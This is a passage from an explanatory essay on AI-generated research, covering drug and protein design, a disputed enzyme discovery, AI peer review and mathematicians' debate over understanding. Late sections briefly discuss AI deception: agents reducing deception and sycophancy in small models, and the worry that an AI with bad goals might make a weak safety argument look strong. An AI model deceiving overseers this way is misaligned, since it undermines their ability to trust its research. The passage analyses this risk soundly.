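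Both analyses started from the same measurements, so their almost perfect agreement about how much the main chemicals had changed ($R^2 = 0.998$, where 1 is a perfect match) mostly confirms that Kosmos did the arithmetic correctly. Kosmos also settled on the same explanation, which is more impressive. It tried to rule out the possibility that the brains were making new nucleotides, but this can't be determined from the data, which contain amounts at one moment and not rates.

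Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues highlight repeat earlier findings in this way. Two others add evidence for known results, one is a new method of analysis, and one is a mechanism in aging neurons that people had not identified. The repeats are good evidence that Kosmos can do competent work, but they gave the scientists who had already made those findings only a check on their results.

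Google's Co-Scientist, whose agents debate and rank hypotheses, repeated a human finding in a more famous case in 2025. José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces build virus-like shells but lack the tails that a virus needs to get into a cell. The laboratory had found that they borrow tails from many different viruses, but had not yet published this. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days.

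Penadés later told New Scientist that the parts of the answer had already been published across several papers. That makes the feat less mysterious. King recounts a similar case from 1986, when Don Swanson proposed fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining papers on fish oil with papers on blood viscosity. No published work had connected the oil with the disorder. Scientists can't read everything, so a program that notices such connections is helpful even if it adds no new fact.

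Comparing two days with several years is misleading because the laboratory spent much of its time on experiments that showed the explanation was true, and Co-Scientist could not do those experiments. If Penadés had had Co-Scientist's list at the start, he might have tested the right idea first and avoided some dead ends.

### Results that a test can settle

A laboratory test can make an AI suggestion usable even if nobody follows the reasoning behind it. Google's team asked Co-Scientist for compounds that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Experts chose some of its candidates for testing, including KIRA6, which had no record against this cancer. KIRA6 inhibited leukemia cells at low concentrations, but many compounds do that in a dish and then fail in patients, so the result justified little more than further experiments.

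Gary Peltz at Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that many liver diseases cause. It proposed three types of drug, and Peltz added two of his own. In tests on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue, two of the AI's three choices reduced the scarring and neither of Peltz's did. If the two that worked had been picked at random from the five, both would have come from the AI's list 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics also disputed the novelty of the result, telling New Scientist that drugs like these were already well known to act against fibrosis.

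Anthropic had two of its models, Opus 4.8 and a preview of Mythos, design protein binders. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a target, which is how many modern drugs work, and designing one from scratch has usually taken engineers months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source design programs and screened the candidates. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked, with success rates ranging from zero on some targets to 90% on others.

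Someone who needs only one working binder can tolerate many failures. If each design independently works with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten works is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

But the average doesn't show that no design worked on some targets, and ten more designs of the same kind would probably fail on those too. A laboratory can't tell in advance whether its target is one of them.

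Adaptyv Bio, a company that runs protein design competitions, judged that Claude had matched or surpassed expert designers at operating protein design tools. This helps biologists, who could previously lose hours getting a structure-prediction program to run. The company also cautioned that curing a disease takes much more than this, so a protein binder is a useful part of a project that people still have to carry out.

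Some problems in AI safety research are testable. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because this comparison uses the agents' best methods, it doesn't show that an agent's typical suggestion is better than a person's.

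A developer whose model has one of these failures could try the winning method and measure the result without first understanding why it works. Understanding matters more for someone who wants to use the method on a much larger model, or on a failure that nobody can yet measure, because the score on the original test is then a poor guide. The TASTE results showed that AI models did much worse at choosing between safety proposals, where no quick measurement was available to correct a bad choice.

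### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological finding that is much harder to put to use. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), compares the finding to the early history of CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defense. Bacteria keep fragments of viral DNA between evenly spaced repeats and use the fragments as guides to find and cut matching viruses. Biologists turned this defense into the leading tool for editing genes.

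Anthropic's scientists asked a group of Claude agents to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that over 21.5 hours, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read. Nineteen reports are a manageable amount to read, while most mathematicians would probably find OpenAI's 722 manuscripts too many.

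One agent made the finding while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It found a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the combination of enzyme, partner gene and repeats ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases". Its scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

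#### Was it new?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022 in unusually large viruses, and the team called them "jumbotrons" but had not published anything about them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, says the team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, and worried that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models.

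Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team could not access them. Mestre later told CNN that he was not alleging deliberate copying and could not prove it. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

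Anthropic's documents partly support him on that narrower point. Its announcement says its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. But as Bot Mutiny points out, the technical report describes a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The initial search, which found the repeats, ran without human intervention.

Outsiders can't compare the two bodies of work until the Copenhagen team publishes its own. If Mestre is right, his team learned little from Anthropic's report. The report may still have helped other biologists, who couldn't use or cite a private draft but can now look for these repeats in their own viruses. Some specialists had less to gain, since many in the field already knew about such systems, according to Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes.

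#### What is it good for?

Anthropic doesn't know what ART does for the virus and hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. There is no evidence that the enzyme can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted by Recul, thinks it is a real change for an agent to follow its own judgment about what matters in the data, but says most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

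Human discoveries often go a long time without a known function. Researchers in Osaka reported the repeats now called CRISPR in 1987 without knowing what they were for. Experiments showed in 2007 that they protect bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 scientists first showed that they could program the system to cut chosen DNA. By that standard, ten weeks without a known function is weak evidence about whether ART will prove useful. However, biologists tend to remember the odd DNA patterns that became tools, and most such patterns never do.

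### Comments on scientists' own drafts

Scientists can also use AI output to improve papers they have already written. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, mentioned above, mainly examines whether AI reviewers' comments are any good. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the pre-review manuscripts.

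A scientist from the relevant subfield judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a composite of all three judgments, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human referee on each paper. The other two models scored about the same as the top-rated referee. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those referees, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

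The format of the reviews favored the AI reviewers. Their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, and they averaged 4.2, while human referees averaged 8.8 and included small points. If the composite is the share of criticisms that passed all three tests, a GPT-5.2 review would contain about 2.5 good criticisms, and a human review of average length with the top-rated referees' score would contain about 4.2. The AI reviewers also attached quotations from the paper to each claim, which presumably helped their evidence scores and may have shown the judges that an AI wrote the review.

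The reviews of one chemistry paper show why authors might want both human and AI reports. A human referee suggested comparing the new method with another that chemists commonly use. An AI reviewer read the submitted code, found that it passed a matrix to a standard routine without a safety check, and showed that the program crashed on certain inputs. Half of the papers came with at least 18 code files, and few referees have time to open them.

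The AI reviewers made mistakes mainly because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's customs, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, or treated minor issues as serious. Authors know their own papers, so they can usually recognize such mistakes quickly. A wrong criticism is therefore much easier to deal with than a wrong finding, which may take a new experiment to expose.

### Where a mathematician's own understanding is the limit

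Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, writes in *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2026) that he uses language models fairly often but doubts that they speed up his research by more than about 15%. He says the main bottleneck is still how well he understands the mathematics, which depends on how long he has spent thinking about it or discussing it with colleagues.

The models help him most with technical jobs. When an example is too messy to compute by hand, he describes it to a coding agent, which writes the program in a fraction of the time he would need. The models are also good at finding papers when he doesn't know the right keywords. He once suspected that any connected network should have a natural collection of polynomials whose size equals the number of its spanning trees, the minimal sets of links that connect every point. That description would have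 been hard to use in an ordinary search, but a model led him almost directly to the relevant work.

These jobs never took up much of his time, which limits how much he can gain. If they make up a share $s$ of a researcher's work and AI does them $k$ times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}.$$

For $s = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, that is about 1.09. Even if the technical work took no time, the factor would be only 1.11.

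Pixton finds the models poor at explaining other people's papers. Their explanations are either full of unimportant details or so short that they become wrong or meaningless. He considers AI summaries dangerous because they can leave out a condition that a theorem needs. He gets better results when he asks whether a statement of his own is obviously false or follows from some standard argument. He has to write out the question carefully first, and doing so often clears up his confusion before he needs an answer.

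His account predates this autumn's models, and he expects other mathematicians' experience to differ. Much of his work is also open-ended, such as looking for a good formula, with no fixed statement to prove. Khanna, Putterman and Song used GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas to solve a much more definite problem.

In Pixton's most detailed example, he asked a model to attempt a proof by a method he had suggested. The result had four main steps. The first contained a small observation that he hadn't made. The other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect proofs, and he spent a few days trying to repair them before replacing all three steps with a better argument of his own. He concluded that he should have noted the observation and ignored the rest.

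## Does it matter whether people understand the research that AI produces?

Pixton could discard most of a model's proof because he found a better argument himself. Number theorists can't do that with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is correct but nobody has yet explained. How much they are missing depends on what research is for, which mathematicians have argued about for most of 2026.

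### Understanding as the product

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning startup, argues that the product of mathematics is understanding and that theorems are a by-product. As evidence, he cites a preprint he wrote in an obscure part of algebra, whose main theorem takes only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but others have cited it dozens of times, and a 700-page book adopted its language.

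One of those definitions was also the key to Bessis's solution of a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. It hardly mattered which David got the credit when both were the same person, but an AI system can now solve a conjecture without giving anyone a new concept.

The example also shows why theorems are more than a by-product. Many definitions look illuminating but never lead to useful results, so the solved conjecture gave other mathematicians a strong reason to learn this one.

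On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medalists made a similar argument in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that companies will announce solutions too fast for anyone to digest, and that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to each other. They don't ask for a ban, and they say that AI could speed up real study. Michael Harris of Columbia University also calls human understanding the primary goal of mathematics in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). He explains there why he coauthored the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a call for action that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June.

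Gowers agreed with much of the medalists' declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, others mainly want to understand and see problems as the means, and many are somewhere in between. He didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. The signatories could reply that mathematicians' motives don't determine the purpose of mathematics, just as a doctor who enjoys diagnosis more than curing people doesn't change the purpose of medicine.

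Gowers does accept that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. He began with the cubes, took the differences between neighbors, and then took the differences of those:

$$\begin{matrix}1&&8&&27&&64&&125\\&7&&19&&37&&61&\\&&12&&18&&24&&\\&&&6&&6&&&\end{matrix}$$

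He noticed that repeatedly taking the differences between successive $n$th powers always leads to a row of $n!$, which for cubes is $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$. This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, but when his teachers later covered these differences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and Gowers still learned from trying it. This supports an objection by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that if the benefit comes from the attempt, people can go on attempting problems that an AI system has solved. But Gans admits that most people need the extra incentive of being first. Gowers was a child who didn't know about Euler's proof, and a young researcher can't build a career on problems with published solutions.

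Shortly before his last conference talk, Bessis found what he considers his best theorem and added it to his final slide, hoping that some young mathematician would develop it. He now thinks that claiming the result removed any incentive to write it up. OpenAI's release in October may have had the same effect on hundreds of problems.

Gans also points out that nobody published a lament when Grigori Perelman solved another Millennium Prize problem in 2002. But Perelman solved one problem, and several teams spent the next few years writing out his argument in full.

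Other critics accuse mathematicians of not living by their stated goal of understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that universities have rewarded output for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing it efficiently. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter argues that a community devoted to understanding would have treated its students and their ideas far better. These are fair criticisms of the profession, but they don't show that understanding is the wrong goal. Collas (2026) accepts both points in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Collas argues that proofs were always a by-product of mathematical work, and that the field wrongly rewarded them as its main product long before AI models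 existed.

András Juhász suspects that mathematicians' goal changed when machines caught up at solving problems. He notes that most mathematicians prized problem-solving until recently, and that the idea of problems as mere proxies has started circulating now that AI can solve them. But Thurston had already defended that idea in 1994, and the philosopher Yehuda Rav did so in 1999 with a thought experiment that Enayat (2026) recounts in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could decide any properly stated mathematical problem. He thought it would be a disaster, because mathematicians get their methods and new questions from proofs and would stop having ideas if they learned only whether statements were true.

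Current AI systems are less harmful than PYTHIAGORA in this respect because they produce proofs as well as verdicts. Li extracted a lemma from OpenAI's short proof about matrix multiplication and used it on another question. But mathematicians have so far learned little more from the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis than they would have from PYTHIAGORA.

### Results that help people who don't understand them

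Juhász thinks mathematics should serve the public first. In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, he imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refuse because they value running the experiments themselves. He asks opponents of AI mathematics why the public should pay for their work if the problems they study have no public value, and argues that if the problems do have value, the public loses something when AI is kept away from them. Juhász believes the problems are valuable, and mentions that researchers have applied several branches of mathematics to detecting and treating cancer.

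The dilemma is a good argument against a ban on AI, which Weinreich comes close to proposing, but the Fields medalists didn't propose one. It also leaves out a third possibility, that the public benefits mainly from what mathematicians learn on the way to a solution. Fermat's Last Theorem has very few uses, but attempts to prove it helped create algebraic number theory, which has many. Juhász could answer that AI proofs contain new techniques too. This is true when people can read them, and he assumes in his own argument that people can check and read the proof.

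Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, doesn't rely on this assumption in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. He compares hard problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great expertise and now requires only a GPS receiver.

People can use GPS without understanding relativity because the system's designers understood it. Relativity makes clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometers in that time, so the engineers had to correct for the difference.

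Aspirin is a better example for Nguyen, because for seventy years nobody knew how it worked. Doctors could still see that it relieved pain. A formal proof gives similar assurance that a theorem is true, so anyone with a precise question can use the answer without understanding the proof.

Cohn objects that people rarely ask the right question. When non-mathematicians pose a mathematical problem, the answer to a different problem would usually help them more, so applied mathematicians have to work closely with the people they advise. For example, a delivery company might ask for the shortest route through 50 stops when traffic changes every hour. A slightly longer route that it can update quickly would be better, but only someone who understands both the mathematics and the deliveries is likely to suggest that.

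Cohn's conclusion that understanding and usefulness are inseparable is too strong, since every theorem that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional over a weekend, even though the answer was unexplained. But mathematicians could use that answer immediately because they understood the question so well, having spent decades working out what would follow from the hypothesis. Few of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release had received that much preparation.

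Funders of mathematics have also asked for more than answers, although Gans says that an outsider could easily conclude from the million-dollar Millennium prizes that mathematicians cared most about solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute pays a prize only if the solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. When the institute set up the prizes in 2000, this meant that experts had to read the proof.

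### A library of every proof

Litt is much more cheerful about a flood of results. He imagines a library that superintelligent AI systems have filled with every possible proof, leaving no new ones for people to write. Scientific American reports his prediction that mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work. Their job is already to try to understand things, and the library would give them more to understand. Litt contrasts this with the first round of First Proof, in which AI systems solved perhaps eight problems and produced thousands of pages of garbage.

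Readers would still have limited time. Suppose that a mathematician takes 10 hours to read a paper properly, and that the value of papers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Papers picked at random are then worth 1/2 on average. If the mathematician instead skims $k$ papers for $w$ hours each and reads the best one, its average value is $k/(k+1)$, so the value gained per hour is

$$\frac{k}{(k+1)(kw + 10)}.$$

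If skimming a paper takes six minutes ($w = 0.1$), the best choice is $k = 10$, which gives about 65% more value per hour than reading at random. Skimming an eleventh paper isn't worth the time, however many more are available. If skimming takes an hour, perhaps because the papers have no overview, the best choice is $k = 3$ and the gain is only 15%.

Litt's argument therefore still holds when reading time is limited, but most of the gain comes from the first few extra papers, and its size depends heavily on how clearly papers are written. The calculation assumes that skimming reliably shows which paper is best and that no paper is worth much more than the average. If a few were worth a thousand times as much as the rest, a long search would be worthwhile, and so would expert help in finding them.

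Weinreich doubts that reading can replace discovery. Mathematicians already produce more than they can absorb, many good papers are never cited, and editors often struggle to find even one referee. Weinreich also argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, so they would understand less if they read proofs instead of writing them. Cohn agrees that nobody can gain a deep understanding by passively absorbing knowledge, even from an excellent teacher.

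But Litt's mathematicians needn't be passive. Cohn spent many years trying to solve the sphere-packing problem that Viazovska solved, and says her solution opened up many lines of work he could contribute to. Sawin improved the bound after reading the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture. But Cohn and Sawin had already become experts by solving problems nobody had solved before, so their success doesn't show how well students would learn if they grew up in the library.

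### Letting machines do the digesting

If people don't have time to digest the proofs, AI systems might do it for them. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. One possible reason is that a machine has little need for the concepts that make a proof easy for people, according to the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*. He thinks of concepts as tools that suit human memory and time, and what people learned at school.

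Venkatesh's main example is a contest problem that AlphaProof solved. The task is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n + b$ and $b^n + a$ is the same for every large $n$. Venkatesh usually looks at remainders after division by a prime number, because most of school algebra still works with those remainders. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by $ab + 1$, and he can only guess why.

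From there, the proof is short. Neither $a$ nor $b$ has a factor in common with $ab + 1$, so for some $k$ both $a^k$ and $b^k$ leave remainder 1. There are two kinds of $n$ to compare:

- If $n$ is one less than a multiple of $k$, then $a \cdot a^n$ leaves remainder 1. So does $a \cdot (-b)$, because $-ab = 1 - (ab+1)$. Therefore $a^n$ and $-b$ leave the same remainder, and $ab+1$ divides $a^n + b$. In the same way, it divides $b^n + a$.
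- If $n$ is a multiple of $k$, the two numbers leave the same remainders as $1 + b$ and $1 + a$.

Since the greatest common divisor doesn't change, $ab + 1$ must also divide $1 + b$ and $1 + a$. But it is larger than at least one of them unless $a = b = 1$, so this is the only solution.

Every step is easy to check, but the proof doesn't explain where $ab + 1$ came from. Venkatesh's own approach does, because working with primes led him to suspect trouble at exactly the primes that divide $ab + 1$. A number theorist can easily translate between the two.

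Other machine proofs are much harder to translate. An older program called OTTER proved that a single equation is enough to define a group, the algebraic structure that describes symmetry:

$$x\,\bigl(y\,(((z z^{-1})(u y)^{-1})\,x)\bigr)^{-1} = u.$$

The proof has about thirty lines, and even a specialist can't easily see how each one follows from the last. Smaller steps would each be easier to follow, but there would be too many of them. Venkatesh concludes that people will understand or care about a machine's proofs only if the machine somehow reflects human psychology. That is hard to achieve, but models trained on human writing may be better able to do it than OTTER was.

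Another machine could use OTTER's theorem without any translation. Weinreich compares people in a world where machines use each other's theorems to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of either a win and a loss or two draws, but only relays moves. This is a serious objection for anyone who plays chess to become good at it, but it won't persuade people who already side with Nguyen, because someone who only needed the points would be satisfied.

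#### What would count as checking?

Enayat recalls Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a proof has to be something people can recognize and reproduce. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was hard to reconcile with this view, because anyone can rerun the cases but nobody can realistically read through them all. If machines digest results for other machines, rerunning and testing will have to replace reading. That works for a formal proof once somebody has confirmed that the statement is the right one, but not for an AI system's explanation of the proof, because a reader who sees only the explanation may not notice a missing condition.

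Most research outside mathematics has no formal proof to check. In AI safety, a company may have to rely on one model's research when deciding whether to release another. In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that evaluating this kind of research is one of the main obstacles to automating it. Experiments that try to improve a measurable score are fairly easy to judge, but arguments about how future systems will behave are much harder, and an AI system with bad goals might deliberately make a weak argument look strong.

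Asking a second AI system for its opinion doesn't solve the problem if people don't yet know whether they can trust such systems. With this in mind, Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write legible solutions, hoping the method would help people oversee models more capable than themselves.

The TASTE results suggest that AI judges are not ready to replace human judges. But the researchers in that study often disagreed about which safety proposals were better, so relying on people doesn't guarantee good decisions either.

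People making such decisions need to understand the research well enough to choose a fair test and notice how the real case might differ from it, but they don't need to follow every step. For example, if an AI system proposes a method for detecting deception, they can train a model to deceive in a known way and see whether the method detects it.

### What could evidence settle?

Gowers and the medalists disagree largely about values, and no experiment can show whether a mathematician should care more about solving problems or about understanding them. Peter Scholze's attachment to human work is also largely a matter of values. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes him comparing mathematical ideas to children, whom he wouldn't want AI to educate. He also generally avoids reading AI-generated text. Juhász sees no reason for the public to prefer a purely human solution,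 though he accepts that people may value one as they value handmade goods.

Several other disputes are about facts. If Cohn is right that results are of little use without understanding, researchers should build more often on AI results that someone has explained. Simply counting how often explained and unexplained results are used would be misleading, because people tend to explain results that already look useful. A funder could avoid this problem by randomly choosing some of a hundred similar results for experts to write up, then comparing how often those and the rest have been used a few years later.

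Weinreich's claim about writing would be easier to test. One group of graduate students could write up a proof from an outline while another studied a finished AI explanation for the same number of hours, and both groups could then try to extend the theorem. The students who used the Loughborough e-Proofs liked them but remembered less, which is a reason to take the claim seriously, though they were undergraduates and the test measured memory.

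Number theory will provide evidence about Rav's prediction, because its most famous question now has an answer that nobody can explain. This is close to the situation he imagined with PYTHIAGORA. Over the next few years, number theorists should have fewer new ideas if Rav was right and be busier than ever if Litt is.
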